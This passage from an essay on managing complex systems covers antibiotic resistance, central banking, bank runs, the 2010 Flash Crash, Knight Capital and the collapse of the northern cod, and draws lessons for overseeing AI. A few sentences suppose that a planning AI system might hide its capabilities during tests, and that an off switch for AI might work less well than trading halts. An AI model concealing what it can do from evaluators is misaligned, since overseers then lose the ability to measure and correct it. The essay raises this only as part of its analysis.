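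The trend since 1990 is less alarming than the total. Annual deaths attributable to resistance rose only from 1.06 million to 1.14 million while the world's population grew by billions, so the rate fell from 19.8 to 14.5 per 100,000 people. These deaths fell by about 60% among children under five, which the researchers link to vaccines and cleaner water, but rose by about 90% among people over 70.

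But the bacteria did become more resistant. The same researchers estimate that, between 1990 and 2019, rising resistance alone would have added 675,000 deaths a year associated with it, but a fall in the overall death rate from sepsis more than offset this, preventing about 3.1 million. Society held the total down mostly by preventing infections and improving care for the sick, and much less by keeping the drugs effective.

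Naghavi and colleagues project 1.91 million deaths attributable to resistance and 8.22 million associated with it in 2050, with 39 million attributable deaths from 2025 to 2050. They extended past trends in the share of deaths due to resistance, using a weighted average of 12 models, and multiplied the result by forecasts of total deaths. Most of the projected rise comes from a larger and older population. The age-adjusted rate of attributable deaths is projected to fall slightly, from 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050. A forecast built on past trends cannot account for a new resistance gene that spreads unusually fast.

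### Why stopping a drug may not restore it

Resistance to a drug usually puts bacteria at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. A bacterium that is resistant because one of its vital molecules has changed, for example, tends to grow more slowly than its susceptible neighbours. If doctors stop using the drug, the susceptible bacteria should therefore become more common again.

How fast susceptible bacteria displace resistant ones depends on the fitness cost of resistance, which is how much it reduces a bacterium's fitness when the drug is absent. MacLean and Vogwill (2014) model this competition in *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance*. If a resistant strain has relative fitness *w*, the ratio of susceptible to resistant bacteria grows by a factor of 1/*w* each generation. They put the average fitness cost of a resistance mutation at about 20%,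 so *w* = 0.8. If 1% of the bacteria that survive treatment are susceptible, they will make up half the population after about 21 generations. With a fitness cost of only 1%, this takes about 457 generations, and with no fitness cost it never happens. The model is crude, as MacLean and Vogwill acknowledge, but it shows why the same policy can succeed against one kind of resistance and fail against another.

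Evolution can also make resistance less of a handicap to bacteria. In a laboratory experiment, Schrag and Perrot grew streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* without streptomycin. The bacteria acquired further mutations that made up for their slower growth, and they stayed resistant, though Schrag and Perrot had expected the resistance to fade. Many later experiments have given the same result. MacLean and Vogwill argue that these experiments exaggerate the problem because they start with resistant bacteria alone, whereas some susceptible ones usually survive in a patient. They point out that in children treated with amoxicillin, resistance in one group of bacteria returned to its earlier level within 12 weeks.

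Resistance has been harder to reverse across whole countries and regions. British doctors cut their prescriptions of sulfonamides, an old class of antibiotic, by 98% during the 1990s. Pennings (2026), in *Drug resistance reversal*, reports that resistance in *E. coli* was still high in 2004. When a Swedish county cut its use of the antibiotic trimethoprim by about 85% for two years, resistance fell only slightly.

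Likely explanations for the persistence of sulfonamide resistance include that it does little harm to the bacteria that carry it and that, in Britain, sulfonamides are still used in animals. Another is that bacteria often carry sulfonamide-resistance genes alongside genes for resistance to ampicillin, streptomycin and trimethoprim, according to *Genomic Microbial Epidemiology Is Needed to Comprehend the Global Problem*. Prescribing ampicillin may therefore help preserve resistance to a sulfonamide that hardly anyone takes.

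### Where restricting use worked

Bans on farm antibiotics have produced the clearest reversals of resistance. Denmark banned the growth promoter avoparcin in 1995, when about 75% of the *Enterococcus faecium* samples from its chickens were resistant to that class of drug. The share fell to about 40% the next year, 20% the year after, and eventually below 5%, where it settled. In China, resistance to colistin in *E. coli* from pigs fell from nearly 50% in 2015 to under 5% in 2018, but the decline began before China's ban took effect in 2017.

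Restrictions on human use have sometimes worked too. After Finland cut macrolide use by about half in the early 1990s, resistance in streptococci fell from 19% in 1993 to 8.6% in 1996. São Paulo restricted over-the-counter antibiotic sales in November 2010. Amoxicillin sales dropped, and *Effect on Antimicrobial Resistance of a Policy Restricting Over-the-Counter Antimicrobial Sales* found that resistance in *E. coli* began to fall in 2012.

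Sometimes the remedy for resistance was more treatment. In the early 1990s, nearly 20% of New York City's tuberculosis cases were resistant to several drugs. The city hired staff to watch patients take their tablets every day until they finished the course, and improved infection control in hospitals, shelters and the Rikers Island jail. Both the number of cases and the share that were resistant fell.

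Pennings collected these cases to show that reversal is possible, and warns that researchers may never publish the failures. We therefore cannot use the list to estimate how often restriction works.

### A success that needs constant upkeep

Antibiotics still do far more good than harm, and using fewer of them would save fewer lives than one might expect. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, estimate from data on 114 countries that a 10% cut in use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, or 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease. People also die from too little treatment. In a trial in Niger, Malawi and Tanzania, described in *Prolonged mass azithromycin distributions and macrolide resistance determinants among preschool children*, giving young children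 azithromycin twice a year cut their death rate by 14%.

Defenders of the argument from past success can fairly count this as a case in which society coped with a system that kept changing. No single treatment was enough, so doctors and chemists used the time each drug gave them to find another or to learn how to make the old ones last. This may become harder, since Naghavi and colleagues report that most drugs in late development are variants of existing classes, and that bacteria often have some resistance to such drugs before they go on sale.

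Much of the world is also poorly equipped to notice when a drug is failing. In November 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) said that only 42 countries had a plan against resistance that was funded, in use and monitored (The Straits Times, *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns*, 2026). Only 36% of countries had a laboratory able to test for all the bacteria and fungi that the WHO tracks.

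Laboratories, where they exist, can usually detect resistance by growing a patient's bacteria in a dish with the drug. Bacteria do not hide their resistance during the test to protect themselves later, as a system that can plan might. They also do not change in anticipation of a new treatment, whereas people often change their behaviour as soon as they expect a new policy.

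## Economies, central banks and automated markets

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against central planning on the grounds that much of the knowledge an economy depends on exists only as scattered facts about particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Such facts soon go out of date, and statistics lose them by lumping together things that differ in location and quality.

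Prices pass on the part of this knowledge that other people need. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because either a source has disappeared or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Canning firms then use less tin or switch to a substitute, the price of the substitute rises too, and the adjustment spreads. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, though hardly any of them know why it became scarce. Hayek compares them to an engineer watching "the hands of a few dials".

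More computing power may not solve the planner's problem. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes a paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that AI planners would lack data, however clever they were. One of his examples is a project in which 160 research teams used machine learning and years of detailed records to predict how families would fare, and did only slightly better than chance. Models have improved a lot since then, but a better model cannot use facts that nobody has recorded.

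Markets, as Hayek describes them, involve a great deal of understanding, although defenders of the argument from past success cite them as something that works without it. The canner understands cans and the shipper understands ships, but no one person knows everything. Brunnermeier calls this collective understanding: a group can understand what no member understands alone, if institutions that the members can trust join the parts together. The Adam Smith Institute's comparison between markets and algorithms leaves out this understanding, and a neural network has no equivalent of "the man on the spot" to whom Hayek wanted to leave decisions.

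A higher price for tin can lead a canner to use less of it, but prices do not keep total spending steady, and they did not prevent the slump that left a quarter of American workers unemployed in 1933. Governments and central banks took on the job of preventing such slumps, which required some account of how the whole economy behaves.

### The Phillips curve

In 1958 A. W. Phillips, an economist in London, plotted British data from 1861 to 1957 and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low, probably because employers bid against one another when workers are scarce. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow sketched a similar curve for American prices. They guessed that stable prices would require unemployment of 5 or 6%, and that unemployment of 3% would come with inflation of 4 or 5% a year. They warned that the curve might shift, but many people treated it as a set of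 options from which a government could choose.

Romer and Romer (2002), in *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy*, traced American officials' economic beliefs through the minutes and internal forecasts of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the annual reports of the president's economic advisers. Officials in the 1950s held the crude but sound view that pushing unemployment too low would only cause inflation, which would probably raise unemployment later. In the early 1960s, officials came to believe that a little more inflation could keep unemployment very low permanently.

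Official US figures for the following years, as annual averages, show what happened.

| Year | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1.0% | 6.7% |
| 1965 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 1969 | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| 1980 | 13.5% | 7.1% |
| 1983 | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| 1987 | 3.6% | 6.2% |

Until 1969 the economy moved along the curve roughly as expected. By 1975 inflation and unemployment were both well above their 1961 levels, a combination inconsistent with the curve. A jump in oil prices in 1973 and 1974 explains part of this, but inflation had begun to climb years earlier.

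### How expectations break the curve

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had each explained in the late 1960s why the trade-off would not last. Workers care about what their wages will buy, so if they expect prices to rise by 5%, they want 5% more pay just to stay where they are. In a simple form, their theory is

*π* = *π*ᵉ + *b*(*u*\* − *u*).

Here *π* is inflation, *π*ᵉ is the inflation people expect, and *u* is the unemployment rate. The natural rate, *u*\*, is the unemployment rate at which inflation equals *π*ᵉ, and *b* measures how strongly inflation responds when *u* differs from *u*\*.

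Suppose the natural rate is 6%, *b* is 0.5, and inflation has averaged 1% for so long that everyone expects 1%. The data will then lie along the line *π* = 4 − 0.5*u*. An economist who fits that line will conclude that cutting unemployment from 6% to 4% raises inflation from 1% to 2%, which looks like a favorable trade-off.

Now the government tries it and holds unemployment at 4%. Inflation is 2% in the first year, as the economist predicted. But people notice and expect 2% the next year, so inflation rises to 3%. It keeps rising by a point a year and reaches 11% in the tenth year. The economist had measured the old relationship correctly, but the 4 in the equation depended on people's expectations, and the new policy changed them.

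In this model, each percentage point of unemployment above 6%, sustained for a year, lowers inflation by half a point. Reducing inflation from 11% to 1% therefore takes about five years of 10% unemployment, and the country loses as many jobs as it gained during the boom.

Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, generalised the point in 1976. Economists now use the term "Lucas critique" for this weakness of models fitted under an earlier policy. Brunnermeier says the usual remedy is to model people's aims and constraints, which should stay the same when the policy changes, and to work out their responses from those.

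The critique also applies to the example above, which assumes that people always expect last year's inflation to continue. If they believed a central bank's promise to end inflation, *π*ᵉ would fall at once. The promise itself would then cause much of the fall in inflation, and far fewer people would lose their jobs.

### The Volcker disinflation

By the 1970s most American officials had accepted Friedman and Phelps's basic idea, but this did not help them much. Romer and Romer find that officials assumed a natural rate of unemployment so low that there always seemed to be room for more expansion. Officials also doubted that higher unemployment would bring inflation down, so they turned to remedies such as wage and price controls. The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low throughout the late 1960s and the 1970s, which was a clear sign of error, but the correction still took more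 than ten years.

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979 and let interest rates rise until the rate on overnight loans between banks passed 19% in 1981. Inflation fell by about ten percentage points in three years. Unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982 and did not drop below 6% until 1987. If the natural rate of unemployment was 6%, the excess from 1981 to 1985 comes to about 13 million person-years of lost work. High American interest rates also helped push Mexico and other indebted countries into crisis.

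Romer and Romer estimate that Volcker or the next chairman, Alan Greenspan, would have set inflation-adjusted interest rates nearly four percentage points higher in the 1970s than the chairmen of the time did. They also find that officials' core beliefs ended the century close to where they had been in the 1950s. This partly supports the argument from past success, since officials in the 1950s managed fairly well with a rough theory. But their successors had a more elaborate theory that was wrong, and it did more damage than rough caution had, as also happened when heart specialists used flecainide.

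### Bank runs and deposit insurance

A bank promises to repay its depositors on demand, but it lends out most of their money for years. Suppose 100 people have each put $1 into a bank that holds $10 in cash and $90 in sound loans. If the bank has to sell loans in a hurry, buyers will pay only 60 cents on the dollar.

Ten withdrawals cause no trouble. If 20 people withdraw, the bank has to sell $16.67 of loans to raise the second $10, and that leaves loans worth $73.33 to repay the other 80. If everyone comes at once, the bank can raise only $64, and the last 36 people in the queue get nothing. Enough fear that a bank will fail can therefore make it fail, because a depositor who expects others to withdraw should hurry to withdraw too, even if she knows that every loan is sound.

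More than 9,000 American banks failed from 1930 to 1933. In January 1934 a new federal agency began to insure deposits, at first up to $2,500 per person, and only nine insured banks failed that year. Insurance does not explain the whole drop, because many weak banks had already closed and the government had put money into others. But it removed insured depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money, since they would be paid even if others withdrew first. The government did not have to know which bank people would fear next, or why.

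Deposit insurance gives depositors little reason to care what their bank does with their money, and some bankers took advantage of this. In the 1980s many American savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, took large risks with insured deposits. Covering their losses cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. Deposit insurance therefore needs supervisors who limit the risks banks take.

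By 2007 a large share of American lending had moved to firms that did the work of banks without insured deposits and often under lighter rules. Investment banks borrowed overnight against mortgage securities. Money market funds took people's savings and promised to buy back their shares for a dollar each on request. When house prices fell, lenders could not tell which firms held the bad mortgages, so they lent less to all of them.

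The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day a money market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that its shares were worth 97 cents, and investors rushed to withdraw their money from similar funds. Most insured depositors left their money in their banks. The panic eased only after the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, the Federal Reserve lent heavily to firms it did not normally support, and Congress approved $700 billion for rescues.

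Policymakers had used deposit insurance to stop the kind of bank run seen in 1933, but much of the financial industry then grew up outside that protection. Runs have also become faster. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, where most deposits were above the insurance limit, withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

### Did management make economies steadier?

The rescue in 2008 was expensive and unpopular, but the slump that followed was much smaller than the Great Depression.

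| United States | Great Depression | 2008 crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output | about 26% | about 4% |
| Fall in non-farm jobs | about 24% | about 6% |
| Highest unemployment | about 25% | 10% |
| Output back to its earlier peak | 1936 | by 2011 |
| Non-farm jobs back to their earlier peak | 1940 | 2014 |

It is harder to say whether ordinary recessions also became milder. The standard figures showed much larger swings before the Depression than after the Second World War, but in the 1980s Christina Romer argued that much of this difference came from how economists had compiled the older figures. Simon Kuznets, who produced the standard estimates, had good records of goods but poor ones of services, transport and distribution, so he assumed that the whole economy rose and fell by the same percentage as goods. Suppose goods make up half of output and fall by 10% while everything else falls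 by 2%. Total output falls by 6%, but this method records a fall of 10%. Correcting for this reduced the measured volatility of the earlier period by about 40%, and Romer found no dramatic improvement after the war.

Many economists disagreed. *The Estimation of Prewar GNP Volatility, 1869-1938* used the better data for 1909 to 1938 to work out how output moved with its components, then applied that relationship to the earlier decades. It estimated that swings in output were 1.43 to 2.16 times as large from 1869 to 1928 as from 1950 to 1980.

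Even the higher figure would be only a modest success for economic policymakers. The comparison leaves out the 1930s, when the United States suffered its worst slump despite having a central bank. Policy also caused some of the postwar recessions, because officials had to bring down inflation they had allowed to build up. But they did avoid a second Great Depression, which matters more than the size of the ordinary swings.

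### The Flash Crash

Automated trading can produce a crisis and a recovery within half an hour. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the joint report of the two federal market regulators, which traces that afternoon's events by following trading in the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

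| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency trading firms, which had probably bought the first batch, sell about 2,000 contracts. The price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
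| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise. |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Buyers vanish for many individual shares. Some trade at a cent, others at $100,000. |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to sensible levels. |

The selling program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When the high-frequency firms began passing the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster even though there were few real buyers. It finished in 20 minutes. The same company had earlier made a sale of the same size using both people and programs that took account of price, and that sale had taken more than five hours. As with the two Amazon booksellers, each program followed a rule that made sense in normal conditions.

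At the worst point of the May 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points and about $1 trillion of market value had briefly disappeared, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the company that runs the Chicago exchange, said the final plunge lasted about half a second. No person could have intervened in that time, so the exchange depended on a pause it had programmed in advance.

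The regulators' explanation was incomplete. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in west London, with placing large fake orders that day to push the price down. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, though economists still disagree about how much the orders contributed to the crash. The five-second pause had worked anyway, because it responded to the price movement and did not require anyone to know the cause.

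### Knight Capital

Two years later Knight Capital, a trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, sets out what went wrong.

In 2003 Knight stopped using software called Power Peg but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the code that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, and nobody retested it. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused an old switch, and on the eighth server that switch still turned on Power Peg.

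At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server started sending orders without stopping. Senior staff could see huge holdings building up in one account, but they could not tell where the trades came from because the account collected them from several sources. While the orders continued, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

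By about 10:15, Knight had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, averaging about 1,500 a second. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of the malfunction. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss took Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. The firm merged with a competitor the year after the malfunction.

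Knight's engineers could read every line of the code, which nobody can do with a neural network, and they still made the problem worse, because they had to diagnose it while it was costing millions of dollars a minute. Simple precautions would have helped more than deeper knowledge. The SEC points out that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data by mistake, but it fixed only that fault and did not ask whether its systems could send out other bad orders.

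### Halting and cancelling trades

A circuit breaker stops trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. The pause gives people time to check whether a price is a mistake, and buyers time to return. In 2010 the rules halted the whole US stock market only if the Dow fell by 10%, so they did not halt it on 6 May. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders went elsewhere. According to CME Group, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-Mini had started trading again.

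Regulators responded by making all exchanges pause trading in a major share for five minutes when its price moves by 10% within five minutes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee on Emerging Regulatory Issues' *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) supported this but noted that a single mistaken trade could set off a pause, that the pause did not prevent that trade, and that it kept trading stopped even if buyers came back within seconds. The committee preferred to first block trades outside a price band, and to pause trading only if this did not bring buyers back. Regulators later adopted a system of this kind.

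Traders also adapt to circuit breakers. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, because investors who feared being trapped by a halt had rushed to sell before it came. In the United States, by contrast, market-wide circuit breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020 and the market kept working.

After the Flash Crash, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. They could do this because buyers and sellers had agreed to the exchanges' rules in advance, the shares and money would not change hands for another three days, and everyone could look up the earlier price.

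Cancelling trades doesn't help everyone who sold at a bad price, and it can harm other traders. A sale at 55% below the earlier price was not cancelled. Some firms stopped trading during the crash partly because they feared cancellations, since a firm that buys shares and resells them is left short if an exchange cancels only the purchase. In Knight's case, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks because most prices had not moved far enough to qualify.

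These measures work because an exchange controls where trading happens and a few minutes without trading do little harm. An off switch for an AI system might have neither advantage, and a central bank has no similar switch for inflation or unemployment.

### Why economies recover

No one can pause an economy, but economies usually recover from slumps because most of what people need for recovery is still in place. The Depression wiped out savings and firms, but workers still knew their trades, and the factories, railways and courts were still there. Hayek attributed the steady flow of goods to "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". That requires a B with the skill and equipment to do A's job, and after most financial crises many people and firms still have both.

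For some people, though, the damage is permanent. Those who start their careers in a recession tend to earn less for ten years or more, and a country never gets back the output it loses in a slump. Slumps can also destroy institutions, as in Germany, where the Depression helped bring Hitler to power.

The managers also had the advantage of being human, like the people they were managing. Volcker could guess, without a theory of the brain, that a union expecting 10% inflation would ask for a 10% raise. Officials could ask the union's leaders what they wanted, or imagine being in their position. Brunnermeier argues that the remedy for the Lucas critique depends on this similarity. Economists can recognise which human aims will stay the same under a new policy because they see the world much as the people they study do. They could not assume this in a market of AI agents.

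## Fisheries and the collapse of the northern cod

A fishery can use up the fish that would have produced its later catches, whereas an economy in a slump keeps most of its workers and machines. The northern cod, which live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, supported fishing for at least four centuries. In the hundred years before 1950, crews took about 250,000 tonnes a year with no obvious sign of decline, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a briefing for Canada's Parliament. No one was managing the stock, and its main protection was probably that small boats could not reach the cod in deep water.

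Large trawlers, many of them European, ended that protection. The catch peaked at about 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *Stock Assessment of Northern (2J3KL) Cod in 2006* (2006) puts the stock of fish aged three and over at about 3 million tonnes in the early 1960s and 0.5 million by the late 1970s. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and excluded most foreign boats. By the mid-1980s the stock had grown to just over 1 million tonnes. At that point the management of the fishery could have served as an example of successful trial and error.

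Canada's fisheries department then aimed to let fleets take about a sixth of the fishable stock each year. A rule like this reduces the catch automatically when the stock shrinks, but only if somebody knows how big the stock is.

### How scientists estimated the stock

Scientists sampled the catch and read each cod's age from rings in its ear bones. They could then add up how many fish from each year's hatch the fleets had caught over time. If fleets caught 30 million fish from the 1970 hatch after 1975, at least 30 million of them must have been alive in 1975. Scientists then added an allowance for natural deaths to estimate how many had been alive in total.

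This works well for past years, but most of the fish alive today have not been caught yet. To estimate the current stock, the scientists also needed measures that rise and fall with it, so they used the catch rates of commercial trawlers and an autumn survey by a research ship. Next year's quota therefore depended on the least certain estimate, and correcting it could take years of further catches.

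The catch rate is the catch *C* divided by the fishing effort *E*, such as hours of trawling. It depends on the size of the stock *N* as follows:

*C*/*E* = *qN*.

Here *q* is the share of the stock that one hour of trawling catches. If *q* stays constant, the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock. If the stock halves while *q* doubles, the catch rate does not change.

*Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reports that the share of a research ship's tows that caught less than 100 kilograms rose from 76% to 97% between 1981 and 1992. But throughout the period, about 1.5% of tows caught more than 500 kilograms. A trawler crew that could find those dense patches of cod would have seen little sign that cod were becoming scarce elsewhere.

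Commercial catch rates and the research survey both misled scientists, at different times. *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton 1997) argues that catch rates tracked the stock reasonably well until 1984 and seriously misled scientists only from about 1988, when the rates rose as the stock fell. Murphy and Shelton blame the inflated estimate of 1987 mainly on the survey, which had produced an abnormally high figure in 1986. They worked for the department whose assessments they were defending, but their point about the survey is specific and easy to check.

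### The warnings and the quotas

In 1986 George Winters, one of the department's own scientists, argued in a paper that the department had overestimated the stock since 1977, and he criticized the reasoning in its latest assessment. Researchers at Memorial University of Newfoundland reached a similar conclusion in a report for inshore fishermen, whose catches had been falling.

Winters was wrong about some things. Winters thought the stock was shrinking between 1983 and 1985, but Murphy and Shelton point out that, by later estimates, it was still growing. The department's advisory committee agreed, however, that past assessments had been too high. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich report in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* that the committee's revised figures implied that fleets had been catching about twice the intended share of the stock. The committee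 still repeated the earlier prediction of growth, and department scientists dismissed the university report as naive.

The quota stayed at or near 266,000 tonnes through 1988. In early 1989 a new assessment showed that the stock was much smaller than the department had believed, and scientists calculated that meeting the target would require halving the catch. These figures come from Emery and from Hutchings and colleagues.

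| Year | Catch that would meet the target | Quota | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 125,000 | 235,000 | 253,000 |
| 1991 | 100,000 | 190,000 | 150,000 |
| 1992 | 50,000 | 120,000 | Fishery closed on 2 July |

The fisheries minister said the 1989 quota would "minimize job losses". The fishery supported about 31,000 jobs, and many coastal towns had little other work. In 1990 an independent panel led by Leslie Harris called for an immediate reduction in fishing, but the minister refused to cut that year's quota further because of the hardship a cut would cause.

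The scientists also contributed to the delay. They calculated that a 1991 quota of 100,000 tonnes would meet the target but advised that there was no need to go that low, so the committee advising the minister never discussed that option. One of the higher options came from a rule that set the next quota halfway between the old one and the target. Such a rule spares fishing crews sudden cuts, but it keeps the quota above the target when the stock is falling quickly.

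*An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* (Bishop, Murphy and colleagues, 1993) dates the first signs of the final decline to the autumn 1990 survey, in the north of the cod's range. By mid-1992, scientists estimated that the spawning stock had fallen in four years from about 400,000 tonnes to between 72,000 and 110,000. On 2 July, the government announced a two-year moratorium, with emergency payments for about 19,000 fishermen and plant workers.

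Scientists are still unsure how much of the collapse was due to fishing. The latest official assessment, the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing rose steeply in the early 1990s, to a rate that would kill more than 90% of older cod in a year. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. But fishing had left the stock less able to withstand bad years.

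In Brunnermeier's terms, the managers had no reliable answer to the one question their rule depended on, which was how many fish there were. That is quite different from not knowing why lithium works.

### Why the early warning is faint

An invented fishery shows how a small, steady excess can destroy a stock. Fisheries scientists often start from the logistic model,

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *H*.

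*N* is the weight of fish in the stock, *r* is the yearly proportional growth rate of a small stock, *K* is the largest stock the sea can support, and *H* is the yearly catch. A small stock adds little weight each year because it has few parents, and so does a very large one because food runs short. Growth peaks at *rK*/4 a year, when the stock is half of *K*. If *r* is 0.3 a year and *K* is 3 million tonnes, the largest catch the stock can sustain is 225,000 tonnes a year.

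Suppose the stock starts at 1.5 million tonnes and the government sets the quota at 250,000, which is 11% too high.

| Year | Stock (million tonnes) | Catch that would stop the decline (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 225,000 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 223,000 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 218,000 |
| 15 | 1.03 | 203,000 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 164,000 |
| 24 | 0.21 | 60,000 |
| 25 | 0 | None left |

In the first five years the stock shrinks by less than 9%. Few surveys could detect that decline, because even the 2026 cod assessment gives a range of about 22% below to 28% above its central estimate. At year 10 a quota cut of 13% would still be enough to stop the decline. By year 24 the government would have to cut the quota by more than three quarters, and by year 25 there are no fish left.

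A rule that takes a fixed share of the stock is safer. Taking 15% a year from this stock would keep it at 1.5 million tonnes indefinitely. But if scientists think there are twice as many fish as there are, which is close to the error the Canadian committee acknowledged in 1986, the fleet will take 30%. The stock then falls to 0.6 million tonnes in ten years and keeps shrinking.

The model also overestimates how quickly the stock recovers. If the government bans fishing in year 24, the modelled stock is back at 1.5 million tonnes in less than nine years.

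### Thirty-four years later

The northern cod kept declining after the moratorium began, and reached their lowest point around 1995. A small coastal fishery opened in 1998, and the government closed it in 2003 after catch rates fell. In the three years to 2005, the survey measure of offshore cod averaged less than 2% of its 1980s level. About 60 to 70% of the younger fish there were dying each year, although almost nobody was fishing for them.

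The commercial fishery reopened in 2024. At the start of 2026 the spawning stock was about 542,000 tonnes, up from 284,000 in 2022. It was 2.3 times the level below which Canada considers the stock critical, and had a 70% chance of being in the assessment's "Healthy Zone". The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced a rise in the quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, still less than a quarter of the 1988 quota.

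Oceana Canada, a conservation charity, objects in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) that the stock looks healthy mainly because the department lowered its benchmarks. The assessment partly supports this objection, stating that revisions to the benchmarks have improved the stock's status more than the number of fish alone would justify. But Oceana Canada goes too far in denying any meaningful increase, since the same assessment reports that the spawning stock nearly doubled in four years.

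Oceana Canada puts total removals under the new quota at more than 65,000 tonnes a year in *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026). According to the assessment, taking 64,301 tonnes a year would give a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 21% if nobody caught any cod. The estimated chance of a return to the critical state is 5%. The minister may have chosen badly but had far better information about the risks than the people who set the quota for 1991.

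Someone who lost a fishing job at 30 in 1992 was 62 when the commercial fishery reopened. For that generation the collapse was irreversible, even if the cod eventually return to their old numbers.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves into a new state that tends to sustain itself. Once some systems cross one, restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state.

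Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands, is a well-documented example. In the 1960s it had clear water and meadows of underwater plants. Sewage then fertilised the algae with phosphorus, and when the phosphorus concentration passed roughly 0.2 milligrams per litre, the water turned murky and the plants disappeared. The authorities began removing phosphorus from the sewage in 1979. The lake stayed murky at concentrations that had once been harmless, and cleared only in the 1990s, when the concentration was below about 0.1 milligrams per litre and fishermen had removed many of its bream.

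The lake had two stable states because the plants help create the conditions they need. They hold the mud in place and shelter the water fleas that eat algae. Without plants, wind and bream stir up the mud, and too little light reaches the bottom for new plants to grow. A manager could have learned from records of the clear years how much phosphorus a clear lake could take, but not how far phosphorus had to fall before a murky one would recover.

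The northern cod recovered very slowly after fishing nearly stopped. Since 2004 fleets have taken less than 5% of the older fish each year. The cod may also have passed a tipping point, but a lack of food could explain much of the delay without one. Capelin, which cod eat, are still well below their numbers before 1991, and the recent growth in cod came as the water warmed and capelin increased.

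### Fisheries that recovered

Many other fisheries have done better. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) compiled trends for fish stocks that scientists formally assess, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the targets scientists propose. In regions with less developed management, fishers caught three times as large a share of the fish, and stocks were half as abundant.

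Managers of these stocks do not fully understand the ocean. According to *Drivers and rates of stock assessments in the United States*, scientists mainly estimate what share of the stock the fleet takes and how many spawning fish remain, and compare each with a target. This strongly supports the argument from past success. But Canada was making the same two estimates for northern cod in the 1980s, before the stock collapsed, so the estimates also have to be roughly right, and governments have to act on them.

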